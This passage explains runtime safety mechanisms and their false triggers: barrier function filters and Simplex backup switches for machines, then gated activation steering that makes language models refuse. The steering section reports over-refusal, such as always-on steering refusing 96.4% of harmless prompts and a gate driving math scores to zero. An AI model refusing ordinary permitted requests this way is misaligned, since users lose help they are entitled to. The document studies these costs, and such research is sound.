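Schneeberger and colleagues keep the filter inactive in the nominal region by replacing the fixed limit $\gamma h$ with a function of the state that they can shape more freely. The function must be loose enough inside the nominal region to allow the original command, and strict enough on the edge of the safe set to keep the machine inside. For the vehicle, the speed limit at 5.5 metres could then rise from 3.5 to 5 metres per second while the limit at 2 metres stays the same.

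The *transitional region* is the part of the safe set outside the nominal region. Here the filter must keep the machine safe and also return it to the nominal region. It uses a second function, $V(x)$, which is negative inside the nominal region, zero on its edge and positive outside, and it allows only commands that make $V$ fall at some minimum rate. If that rate is never below $l$, a machine that starts at $x_0$ reaches the nominal region within $V(x_0)/l$ seconds, and the original controller then runs alone again.

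This requirement is stricter than safety. If the vehicle's nominal region were 2.5 to 8 metres, the filter would override a controller that parked at 2.3 metres, even though that position is safe. Enlarging the nominal region leaves more behavior unchanged, but it shrinks the transitional region and so gives the filter less room to bring the machine back smoothly.

### What sum-of-squares optimization certifies

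The design depends on inequalities that must hold at infinitely many states, so testing states one by one can't prove them. Schneeberger and colleagues use *sum-of-squares optimization*, which applies when the functions are polynomials. A sum of squares can't be negative, so any polynomial that equals one is nonnegative everywhere. For instance, $x^2 - 2x + 2$ equals $(x-1)^2 + 1^2$.

The method can also prove that an inequality holds inside a region. Suppose we want to show that $1 - x$ is nonnegative wherever $1 - x^2$ is. The proof is the identity

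$$1 - x = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x^2)$$

The first term on the right is nonnegative everywhere, and the second is nonnegative inside the region. A computer can search for such identities and use them to certify every state in the region at once.

The first search looks for the filter's barrier functions and $V$ together. It certifies that the three sets are nested, that the nominal region is invariant under the original controller, and that a single command can always satisfy both the safety and return conditions within the actuators' limits. A second search finds the state-dependent limits that keep the filter inactive in the nominal region. The method needs a polynomial model in which the command enters linearly. A failed search doesn't prove that no suitable filter exists, since higher-degree polynomials might work.

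The case study is a simulated converter between a three-phase power grid and a direct-current link. Its state consists of the link's voltage and two components of the current. The voltage must stay between 0.2 and 1.2 times its rated value, and the current may not exceed 1.2 times its rated value. The original controller responds in proportion to the errors in voltage and current.

Schneeberger and colleagues compared their filter with a basic barrier filter that used the same barrier functions. With a rate constant of 10, the basic filter disturbed the original controller inside the safe set, and the converter settled much more slowly. With a constant of 100, the disturbance disappeared and both filters closely followed the original controller. In this case, tuning the basic filter achieved nearly the same result as their design, but their design guarantees that result in advance, along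 with a return to the nominal region.

In another simulation, the converter exceeded its limits when the original controller ran without a filter. It also did so with the basic filter, whose design did not account for the limits on the converter's input. The filter computed a command that the converter could not carry out, the simulation replaced it with the nearest possible one, and the voltage left its permitted range. The new filter kept the converter within all its limits.

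Computation time grows quickly with the number of state variables. With three, the first search took about six minutes. When Schneeberger and colleagues added a fourth to let the desired current vary, it took about 80 minutes.

### Side effects once the filter acts

A barrier filter guarantees that the machine stays in the safe set, but not that it still performs its task. Mestres and colleagues study nominal controllers that, without a filter, bring the machine to its target from any starting state. With a filter, the machine may get stuck, circle forever or drift away without limit.

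An *undesired equilibrium* is a resting point other than the target. Suppose a robot moving on a flat surface drives straight toward a target at the origin, with a speed equal to its distance from the target. A round obstacle of radius 1 metre is centred 3 metres to the right of the target, and the robot starts 6 metres to the right. The robot reaches the far side of the obstacle at 4 metres, where the nominal command points directly into it. The filter removes the part of the motion that points into the obstacle. Here that is all of the motion, so the robot stops permanently.

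Mestres and colleagues prove that, with this kind of filter, such a point can arise only on the edge of the safe set, and only where the filter's correction exactly cancels the nominal motion. The location of these points doesn't depend on $\gamma$, so choosing $\gamma$ to reduce false triggers does not remove them.

An undesired equilibrium is worse if it is stable, because every run that starts close enough to it ends there. The one in the robot example is unstable, so a robot that starts slightly to one side slides around the obstacle and reaches the target. For a single bounded obstacle in a plane, Mestres and colleagues prove that if each undesired equilibrium is either stable or a saddle point (stable in one direction and unstable in another), the number of them is odd, so there is always at least one. If there are three, one of them is stable. If instead the safe set is bounded, the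 number is even and can be zero.

A *limit cycle* is a loop that the machine repeats forever. A large enough $\gamma$ rules out limit cycles in a plane, but it may not in three dimensions. Mestres and colleagues construct an example with a spherical obstacle and a nominal controller that makes the machine spiral in toward its target. With the filter, some runs instead circle on the surface of the sphere forever, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

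A run is *unbounded* if the state grows without limit. If the edge of the safe set is bounded, as it is around a finite obstacle, then for any bounded set of starting points, a large enough $\gamma$ keeps every run bounded. Unbounded runs are a risk when the edge is infinitely long, as when the safe set is everything on one side of a line. For any linear machine with fewer independent commands than state variables, some safe set of this kind has starting points from which the state grows without limit under every controller that keeps the machine safe. A better filter can't fix this, because the safety requirement itself causes it.

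Choi and colleagues study a related failure in which part of the state diverges out of the barrier function's view. In their linear example, the command drives $x_2$, which in turn drives $x_1$, and the filter has to keep $x_1$ from going negative. A third variable changes at the rate

$$\dot x_3 = 3x_1 + x_2 + a x_3$$

The nominal controller stabilizes all three variables for $a = -1$ and $a = 1$. With the constants Choi and colleagues chose, the filter keeps $x_1$ and $2x_1 + x_2$, and therefore their sum $3x_1 + x_2$, from going negative. If $a = 1$ and $x_3$ is positive, $x_3$ grows at a rate of at least $x_3$ with the filter, and no command the filter permits can bring it back down. If $a = -1$, $x_3$ decays by itself, and the filtered machine reaches its target.

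In the simulation with $a = 1$, the unfiltered run never violated the safety requirement. The filter acted only because $x_1$ was falling faster than the barrier condition allowed, and this false trigger made $x_3$ grow without limit.

For linear systems with a single control input, Choi and colleagues prove that their conditions for keeping the state bounded hold only if the part of the system that the barrier function doesn't capture is stable on its own. They advise against using the filter when $a = 1$.

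### Remedies

Besides reducing false triggers, a large enough $\gamma$ rules out limit cycles in a plane and keeps runs bounded near finite obstacles. It doesn't move undesired equilibria, so changing those requires a different nominal controller or a different way of measuring the size of a correction.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the nominal controller, $\gamma$ and the measure of correction size together. The algorithm rewards simulated runs that end near the target and keeps the nominal controller stable throughout training. Before training, the filtered robot had three stable undesired equilibria and one unstable one in a plane with five elliptical obstacles inside a box. After training, all remaining undesired equilibria were unstable, and every simulated run reached the target.

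But this remedy changes the nominal controller, so it doesn't suit the industrial case that motivated Schneeberger and colleagues, where the controller must stay as it is. It suits projects that design the controller and the filter together, though even there it can't handle every obstacle. Mestres and colleagues give an obstacle that creates stable undesired equilibria for every stabilizing nominal controller.

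The nominal-region design keeps the original controller and prevents the machine from getting stuck in the transitional region by requiring $V$ to keep decreasing there. But in a plane with an obstacle, no continuous controller can bring the machine from every safe starting point to a single resting point, so the guarantee can't cover all of them.

To keep internal states from diverging, Choi and colleagues add a second condition that stabilizes the variables the barrier function doesn't depend on. This works if the machine has a spare control input. They simulated a pole on a moving cart, where the controller could apply both a force to the cart and a torque to the pole. The pole had to stay within 60 degrees of upright. An ordinary barrier filter kept the pole within this limit, but the cart drifted away. With the second condition, the pole reached its intended angle and the cart stayed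 in place.

### What the guarantees assume

The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the state still stays inside a somewhat larger set. Suppose the vehicle from the wall example rolls toward the wall 0.5 metres per second faster than commanded, perhaps because of a slope, and a faulty controller always commands it to move forward. With $\gamma = 1$, the filter lets the vehicle settle at a gap of 1.5 metres, less than the required 2.

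Engineers can compensate by giving the filter a required gap of 2.5 metres. The vehicle then settles at 2 metres as intended, but the filter interferes with the good controller between 3.5 and 7.5 metres instead of between 4 and 7. Uncertainty about the machine therefore leads to more false triggers unless engineers also raise $\gamma$.

The nominal-region guarantee also requires an accurate model of the original controller, because the proof that the region is invariant depends on that controller's behavior. Schneeberger and colleagues leave the effect of errors in this model to future work. A disturbance can also push the machine out of the nominal region, and the filter may then act even though the controller did nothing unusual.

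Both the trigger and the correction depend on the measured state. If a distance sensor reads 0.3 metres too long, a vehicle that the filter holds at a measured 2 metres is actually at 1.7. Errors can also cause false triggers, especially if the filter has its own sensor. Suppose $\gamma$ is exactly 10/7 and the filter's sensor reads 0.1 metres shorter than the controller's. When the controller measures 5.5 metres and commands 5 metres per second, the filter computes a limit of 4.86 and intervenes. To avoid false triggers, an engineer should set $\gamma$ somewhat above the smallest value that works with perfect measurements.

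Finally, the machine must be able to carry out the correction. The higher-order condition above requires a vehicle 7 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 5 metres per second, to brake at 5 metres per second squared. If ice limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, no available command satisfies the condition, and the quadratic program has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute in advance where a solution exists, for linear machines with linear safety limits. The method also identifies conflicts between safety and actuator limits that no rate constant can resolve.

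A filter can also be designed to recover from states outside the safe set. Wabersich and colleagues compute a larger set from which the machine can still recover, even under disturbances of a chosen size, and certify a slightly shrunken copy of it as the safe set. In a simulation of five linked inverted pendulums with random commands, the system started outside the safe set and the filter brought it back in. A wider gap between the two sets makes the safe set smaller, so the filter restricts the controller more during normal operation.

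## Building a Simplex switch to a backup controller

A Simplex switch gives control of the machine to a backup controller until the danger has passed, instead of correcting the main controller's command as a barrier function filter does. It is useful when engineers can't find a good barrier function for a machine but have a simple controller they trust.

### The three parts

The *high-performance controller* controls the machine in normal operation. It can be a neural network or any other program that nobody has proved safe. The *backup controller* is simpler and usually slower, and engineers have verified what it can do. The *decision module* contains the trigger and determines which controller is in use. Engineers originally used this design to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex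 Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare the Simplex design to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and second brakes. The car stays safe however badly the student drives, as long as the instructor can drive and takes over in time. For the same reason, only the backup and the decision module need certification. While the high-performance controller is in charge, the decision module checks that the backup could still make the machine safe. Before the backup loses that ability, the module switches to it, and the backup's own safety proof then applies.

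The argument assumes that the untrusted controller can't interfere with the backup or the decision module, for instance by crashing the computer they share. Nesti and colleagues balanced a pendulum with a neural network running under Linux and put the backup and the decision module in a separate virtual machine on the same chip. Their decision module also switches to the backup if the neural network's command arrives late.

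### The recoverable set

A state is *recoverable* if the backup can take over there and keep the machine safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines the *recoverable set* as a set of permitted states that the machine never leaves while the backup is in control. This is a safe set in the sense used for barrier filters, but for one particular controller. If the backup brakes gently, the recoverable set is smaller than the brakes would allow, so the switch has to fire earlier. This causes false triggers even if the backup is safe.

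The decision module checks the state only at intervals, so if it waited until the machine reached the edge of the set, the machine could leave the set before the next check. Mehmood and colleagues therefore shrink the set by the largest change that could happen between two checks, and the module switches to the backup controller at the first check where the state is outside the smaller set.

### A switching rule for braking

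Suppose a car drives toward a stationary obstacle at $v = 20$ metres per second. The backup brakes at $b = 6$ metres per second squared, so the bare stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{400}{12} \approx 33.3 \text{ metres}$$

The decision module checks every $T = 0.1$ seconds. In the worst case, the high-performance controller accelerates at $a = 2$ metres per second squared until the next check. The car then covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs another 34.0 metres to stop. The switch must therefore fire if the gap is below

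$$d = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b} \approx 36.0 \text{ metres}$$

The extra 2.7 metres are needed because checks happen only ten times per second, even with perfect sensors and brakes that respond at once. Worse equipment needs a larger margin. To see when this margin produces false triggers, suppose a competent high-performance controller starts to brake at a gap of 41 metres, slows at 5 metres per second squared, and stops 1 metre from the obstacle, so it never needs the backup.

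| What the designer has to allow for | Switching gap at 20 m/s | Effect on the competent controller |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every 0.1 s, perfect sensors | 36.0 m | none |
| Checks every 0.2 s | 38.7 m | backup takes over at about 11 m/s |
| Distance reading up to 1 m too long, speed reading up to 0.5 m/s too low | 38.8 m | backup takes over at about 13 m/s |
| Checks every 0.5 s | 47.0 m | backup takes over before the controller starts to brake |
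| Wet road, braking at only 4 m/s² | 53.0 m | backup takes over before the controller starts to brake |

The second row and the last three each change one thing from the first row. Every takeover in the table is a false trigger, including the one in the last row if the road is in fact dry. The takeover in the third row is the easiest to miss in testing, because the switching gap at full speed is below 41 metres and the controller starts to brake without a takeover. The real gap then shrinks faster than the switching gap, and the two meet halfway through the stop. To establish claim (b), that the trigger does not fire in normal use, an engineer has to check the rule against the whole of each normal run.

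### Computing the rule

The car's recoverable set can be written as one formula. For most machines, engineers have to approximate the set, either in advance or while the machine is running.

Precomputed sets take little computation to check. For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues fitted an ellipsoid inside the region from which the backup restores balance. The decision module computes a single number, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid, and this took less than half a microsecond. But an ellipsoid rarely has the same shape as the true region, so the switch fires unnecessarily in states outside the ellipsoid that the backup could still handle.

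*Online reachability* means computing, at each check, every state the machine could reach in the near future. Musau and colleagues used it on a one-tenth-scale race car. Their decision module computes the area the car could occupy if it followed the proposed command, and the area an opponent could occupy if it kept its speed and direction. If the car's area overlaps with an obstacle or the opponent's area, the backup takes over. Because the calculation covers only the present situation, it can be less cautious than a set that must be valid everywhere. However, it has to finish before the next command is due, and its prediction for the opponent is wrong if the opponent swerves.

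### Black-Box Simplex

Both methods can be difficult if the backup is itself too complex to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for a verified backup by checking individual plans instead. At each step:

1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The backup writes a plan that starts with this command and continues with an escape, such as pulling over and stopping.
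3. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if the machine stays safe throughout and can repeat the last command forever without danger.
4. If the decision module accepts the plan, it stores the plan and sends the first command, which is the one the high-performance controller wanted. Otherwise it sends the next command from the last plan it accepted.

If the machine starts with a safe plan, it always has one, because the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan. This proves soundness whatever the two controllers do, provided the model of the machine is accurate. If the machine's behavior is uncertain, the decision module has to compute reachable sets instead of running a single simulation.

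Mehmood and colleagues also prove a pass-through theorem, which has stricter conditions. The high-performance controller keeps control at every step if its commands always leave some escape open, the backup always finds an escape when one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. A bad backup therefore can't make the machine unsafe, but it can cause false triggers. If the backup fails to find an existing escape, or the simulation runs out of time, the decision module rejects a good command.

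The first of two sets of simulations tested the method on robots that started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The second set used a detailed flight model of the F-16, with all the aircraft flying toward the center of a circle. The backup consisted of neural networks derived from a drone collision avoidance system that engineers had designed mainly for two aircraft. The "original system" in the table is these networks without the plan check. Black-Box Simplex had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

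| Aircraft | Closest distance, original system | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The four-aircraft case is the most relevant to the pass-through property. Both systems were safe, but the original sent the aircraft on wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex changed their straight paths only as much as the limit required. This also meant the aircraft passed much closer to each other, so the 1,500-foot limit has to be one that people actually accept.

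Computing time could be a problem for the largest case. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that rate, a single processor would need about 16 seconds to simulate one minute of flight for 15 aircraft, but the model chooses a new command every two seconds. The aircraft would stay safe on their stored plan, but they would rarely use the high-performance controller.

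### Handing control back

The simplest return rule gives control back to the high-performance controller as soon as the switching condition no longer holds. This works badly in the braking example. Suppose the switch fires at 20 metres per second and a gap of 36.0 metres. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the car is moving at 19.4 metres per second with a gap of 34.03 metres. The switching gap at that speed is 33.96 metres, so the high-performance controller regains control. If it holds its speed, the switch fires again at the next check, and the brakes have gone on, off and on again within 0.2 seconds.

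Engineers call this *chattering*. It wears out actuators and can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning stricter than the condition for switching to the backup. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum switches to the backup when its index reaches 1 and returns only when the index is below 0.1. Mehmood and colleagues' 2020 design returns control only if the trigger can't fire again for a chosen number of checks, whatever the high-performance controller does.

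A stricter return rule keeps the backup in control for longer. Suppose the car's high-performance controller gets control back only if it could then accelerate for a full second and still leave room to stop. Starting from the same 36.0 metres, the backup brakes for more than three seconds, until the car has slowed to about 1 metre per second. This rule ends the chattering, but a single false trigger now nearly stops the car.

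A third option is a fixed waiting period, or *dwell time*. It has to be long enough for the slowest recovery, so after a faster one the backup stays in control longer than necessary.

### Full handover or small correction

Even without chattering, a handover can be abrupt. In the braking example, the command can jump from accelerating at 2 metres per second squared to braking at 6. A barrier filter would have started earlier with a small correction and increased it as the gap closed.

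*Blending* sends the machine a weighted average of the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the backup as danger approaches. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the two commands can cancel each other. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average goes straight into it. Blending is also hard to prove safe, and the backup may have to start contributing before it is needed, which alters some commands that should pass through unchanged.

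Jäger and colleagues note that filters can chatter too, when small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set turn the constraint on and off, and that for some machines the optimization is too hard to finish reliably in time. A switch needs no optimization while the machine is running, and its backup can carry out a maneuver whose steps must come in the right order, such as rolling an aircraft level before pulling up. A filter's small corrections are probably less disruptive for a machine that runs close to its limits all day. A switch makes more sense if interventions are rare and the priority is a backup that engineers can fully analyze.

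### Results with learned controllers

Recent work mostly uses the Simplex design to protect machines from errors by their neural network controllers. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues trained a controller for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path, about the space it has on a sidewalk. They also kept a second version that they had stopped training early. The backup controller steers toward a point 1 metre ahead on the path and drives at no more than 0.5 metres per second.

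To find the recoverable set, they simulated the backup from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. The largest deviation among the states from which it reliably recovered was 0.681 metres. The robot can move 0.05 metres between checks, so they set the switching limit at 0.631 metres. The results below are from simulations on a track with sharp corners.

| Controller | Largest deviation from path | Average speed |
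|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Learned, with switch | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained, with switch | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

The switch kept both learned controllers within the limit. But on this track the backup alone was as fast and stayed closer to the path, so the robot would have done just as well without a learned controller. One reason is the 12.45-second dwell time, the longest the backup had needed to settle in the simulations. On a gently curving track, the learned controller averaged 0.543 metres per second with the switch and 0.544 without it, and Jäger and colleagues conclude that the switch did not need to fire. The switch should stay inactive like this in normal use, but the result covers only one easy track.

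The deviation of 0.936 metres was well above the analysis's worst case of 0.681 metres, because the random paths had no corners as sharp as those on the track. A recoverable set computed from sampled simulations is an estimate, so the backup's guarantee is no more reliable than that estimate.

The group's 2026 paper replaces the sampled set with a computed proof and describes two changes meant to make the switch less cautious. First, because the recoverable set depends on how sharply the path bends, the computer prepares a separate set for each range of curvature, and the decision module uses only the sets for the stretch ahead. Second, there are two backups, a slow one that can recover from more states and a fast one that recovers sooner. The high-performance controller keeps control as long as either backup could recover the robot.

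In 1,000 simulated runs with an artificial steering fault, the switch with both backups fired at an average deviation of 0.439 metres, compared with 0.406 for the slow backup alone and 0.392 for the fast one. Using both backups therefore let the robot deviate slightly further, by 8 to 12 percent, before the switch fired. The robot stayed within 1 metre in every run.

The decision module predicts where the robot will be after the proposed command, and it had to look further ahead on the physical robot than in simulation. One step of 0.05 seconds was enough in simulation, but Jäger and colleagues found deviations of more than 5 metres with that setting on the physical robot. Ten steps were still too few for the pair of backups, which let the robot stray slightly too far twice on one track and once on another. With 15 steps, every configuration stayed within the limit. Looking further ahead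 makes the switch happen earlier, so the mismatch between the model and the robot removed some of the freedom that the better sets had gained.

They then used the switch to protect a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a human operator. In three runs on an outdoor track, with a setting of 12 steps, the backup intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. These counts leave out activations at the start and end of each run, which came from jumps in the data. Each check took the decision module 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, with 50 available. Three runs are too few to estimate a false-trigger rate, and it's unclear whether the robot would have left its corridor without the interventions.

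Some false triggers had an identifiable cause. In an earlier test on a circular track, the backup took over for a single step because the navigation software had replanned the path and the curvature jumped. The decision module estimates curvature from nearby points on the path. If it uses few points, noise causes false triggers, but if it uses many, the estimate smooths over sharp bends and the switch can fire too late.

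### Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, has the same three parts, with the pilot as the high-performance controller and the automatic recovery maneuver as the backup. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that the Air Force Research Laboratory developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, which account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

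The developers of Auto GCAS ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, which changes the switching rule. The car's rule sets only the latest moment to switch, so a cautious engineer can always make it switch a few metres earlier. Auto GCAS also has an earliest moment, set by the 1.5-second threshold from the pilot tests that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Allowances for sensor errors and slow checks have to fit within those 1.5 seconds. If they didn't, the developers would have to improve the sensors or the prediction, because switching earlier would interfere with pilots.

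The system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti Collision Software Integrated into First F 35s* (2019) put the figure at eight pilots. Neither count includes unwanted activations. The best public evidence that these are rare, though indirect, is that air forces keep buying the system. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. In December 2026, Israel's defense ministry signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit it to the country's F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

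## Gating activation steering in a language model

Barrier filters and Simplex switches act on the command that leaves a controller. In a language model, engineers can intervene earlier, on the activations from which the model computes its next token. *Activation steering* adds a vector to these activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. The trigger is a gate that determines whether to add the vector, or how much of it to add.

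### Extracting a steering vector

To build a steering vector for refusal, engineers collect examples in which the model refuses and examples in which it complies. They record the activation $h$ at one layer for each example and subtract the two averages:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{refuse}} - \bar h_{\text{comply}}$$

Subtracting the averages mostly cancels whatever the two sets share, such as topics or grammar. For example, using two numbers instead of the thousands in a real activation, if the refusing examples average $(3, 4)$ and the complying ones $(3, 2)$, then $r = (0, 2)$. While the model runs, the program adds $\alpha r$ to $h$ at that layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A small $\alpha$ may have no effect, and a large one can make the text incoherent.

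*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of this method. They combine 100 harmless instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me") to make 10,000 contrasting pairs. Their vector is the direction in which the centered activations vary most.

How well a single steering vector works depends on the examples used to derive it. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared two kinds of contrast on two small models. Contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones gave a single direction that was enough to switch safety refusals on and off. The other contrast, between refusals and compliant answers to the same harmless questions, was meant to capture refusal in general, but even five directions did not control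 it reliably. Even when a gate fires correctly, therefore, the vector may still fail to produce a refusal.

A steering vector without a gate has the opposite problem, because $h + \alpha r$ adds the same vector whether or not the prompt is harmful. Suppose the two-number model refuses whenever the second number is above 2.5. It would answer a disguised harmful prompt at $(4, 1)$, but adding $r$ moves the prompt to $(4, 3)$ and the model refuses. Adding $r$ also moves a harmless prompt from $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 3)$, so the model refuses that too. When Lee and colleagues added their vector on every input, the chatbot Qwen 1.5 refused 96.4% of harmless prompts.

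### How CAST gates the vector

Lee and colleagues' method, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), adds the refusal vector only if the prompt passes a test. It works in five steps:

1. **Condition vector.** Engineers extract a second vector $c$ in the same way, this time from harmful and harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, 90 in each of 45 categories, and paired each with an ordinary instruction from a dataset called Alpaca.
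2. **Similarity test.** When a prompt arrives, the program projects its activation $h$ onto $c$ and computes the cosine similarity between $h$ and the projection. Apart from a squashing function that Lee and colleagues add in practice, this equals $|h \cdot c| / (\|h\|\|c\|)$.
3. **Threshold.** The gate compares the similarity with a threshold $\theta$ and outputs 1 or 0. In some models, harmful prompts score above the threshold, and in others below it. For a model called Hermes 2 Pro, the gate fires when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048.
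4. **Behavior vector.** If the gate outputs 1, the program adds the refusal vector at several later layers. If it outputs 0, the program multiplies the vector by zero.
5. **Continuation.** The program runs the test only once, while the model reads the prompt. If the gate fires, the program adds the behavior vector for every token of the reply.

Step 4 guarantees claim (a). When the gate is closed, the activations are unchanged, so the same random draws produce the same text.

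Because of step 5, CAST is a latched mechanism that tests each prompt once and keeps the result for the whole reply. A false trigger therefore steers the entire reply. If the test misses a trigger, the reply stays unsteered even if the text turns harmful halfway through.

CAST can combine several conditions, for example to refuse if a prompt contains hate speech *or* asks for legal advice. Each condition added this way raises the chance of a false trigger. If five conditions each trigger independently on 1% of harmless prompts, at least one will trigger on 4.9% of those prompts.

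### The 2024 results

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from the Sorry-Bench benchmark and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The models are old now, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused, for five of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: always on | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: always on | Harmless: CAST |
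|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |

The gate removed most of the refusals of harmless prompts that always-on steering caused, and kept most of the gain on harmful prompts. For Qwen, refusals of harmless prompts rose from none to 11 in 500. Zephyr had the largest rise, from one to 34.

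These refusal rates can undercount false triggers, because the gate can fire on a harmless prompt without causing a refusal. This is clearest in Danube, where steering on every prompt raised refusals of harmless prompts by only 45.4 percentage points, so most still got an answer. CAST added six refusals in 500 harmless prompts. If steering caused refusals at about the same rate when the gate fired, the gate fired on about 13 of those prompts, and about seven got a steered answer that the refusal rate doesn't count.

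The measurement can also overcount refusals. Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier flagged it or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "illegal" and "harm". A helpful answer about crop damage could count as a refusal if it used the word "harmful".

### A threshold chosen for F1

To find the threshold, Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction and kept the one with the highest *F1 score* on their examples:

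$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct firings, $FP$ the number of false triggers and $FN$ the number of missed triggers. F1 weights false triggers and missed triggers equally, and it depends on the mix of examples, which was half harmful and half harmless. Neither the equal weighting nor the even mix suits a chatbot whose users mostly ask ordinary questions.

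Suppose gate A detects 95% of harmful prompts and fires on 5% of harmless ones, while gate B detects 88% and fires on 0.5%. On 1,000 prompts of each kind, A has an F1 of 0.950 and B has 0.934, so the search would choose A. Now suppose that 1,000 of a million real requests are harmful. Gate A detects 950 of them and fires on 49,950 harmless requests, while B detects 880 and fires on 4,995. Choosing A therefore adds 70 detections and about 45,000 false triggers. To get a particular false-trigger rate, a designer would have to choose the threshold for that rate directly.

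Lee and colleagues also took their harmless prompts for both training and testing from a single source, Alpaca, whose instructions ask for things like a list of world religions. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested CAST on other tasks with three different models. Without steering, the models solved 79% to 96% of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark. With CAST, all three scored 0% on both GSM8K and a harder set of math problems.

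Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the gate, which they believe classified math problems as malicious. The same gate did far less damage on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the share of questions the models answered fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. CAST was a rival method in this comparison, and a different threshold might have avoided the collapse. Even so, a gate's false-trigger rate on one kind of harmless prompt can be a poor predictor of its rate on another.

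### AlphaSteer and the null space

AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' own method, has no threshold. It computes the added vector from the activation itself, with a learned matrix $\Delta$ and a strength $\lambda$:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The matrix should turn harmful activations into the refusal vector and harmless ones into zero. The two-number model shows how this can work. Take two harmless activations, $(2, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$. A row $(p, q)$ of the matrix gives zero on both if $2p + q = 0$, so every row has to be a multiple of $(1, -2)$. These multiples make up the *null space* of the sample. The harmful activation $(4, 1)$ is not on the same line as the harmless ones, and $(1, -2)$ gives $4 - 2 = 2$ on it. To turn it into $r = (0, 2)$, set the first row to zero and the second to $(1, -2)$:

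$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \Delta\begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta\begin{pmatrix}4\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model now refuses the harmful prompt, and the two harmless activations stay exactly where they were.

The constraint covers only activations on the line through the sample, and a new harmless prompt's activation may not be on that line. For example, if its activation is $(4, 1.4)$, the matrix adds $4 - 2.8 = 1.2$ to the second number, raising it to 2.6. The model refuses because this is above 2.5.

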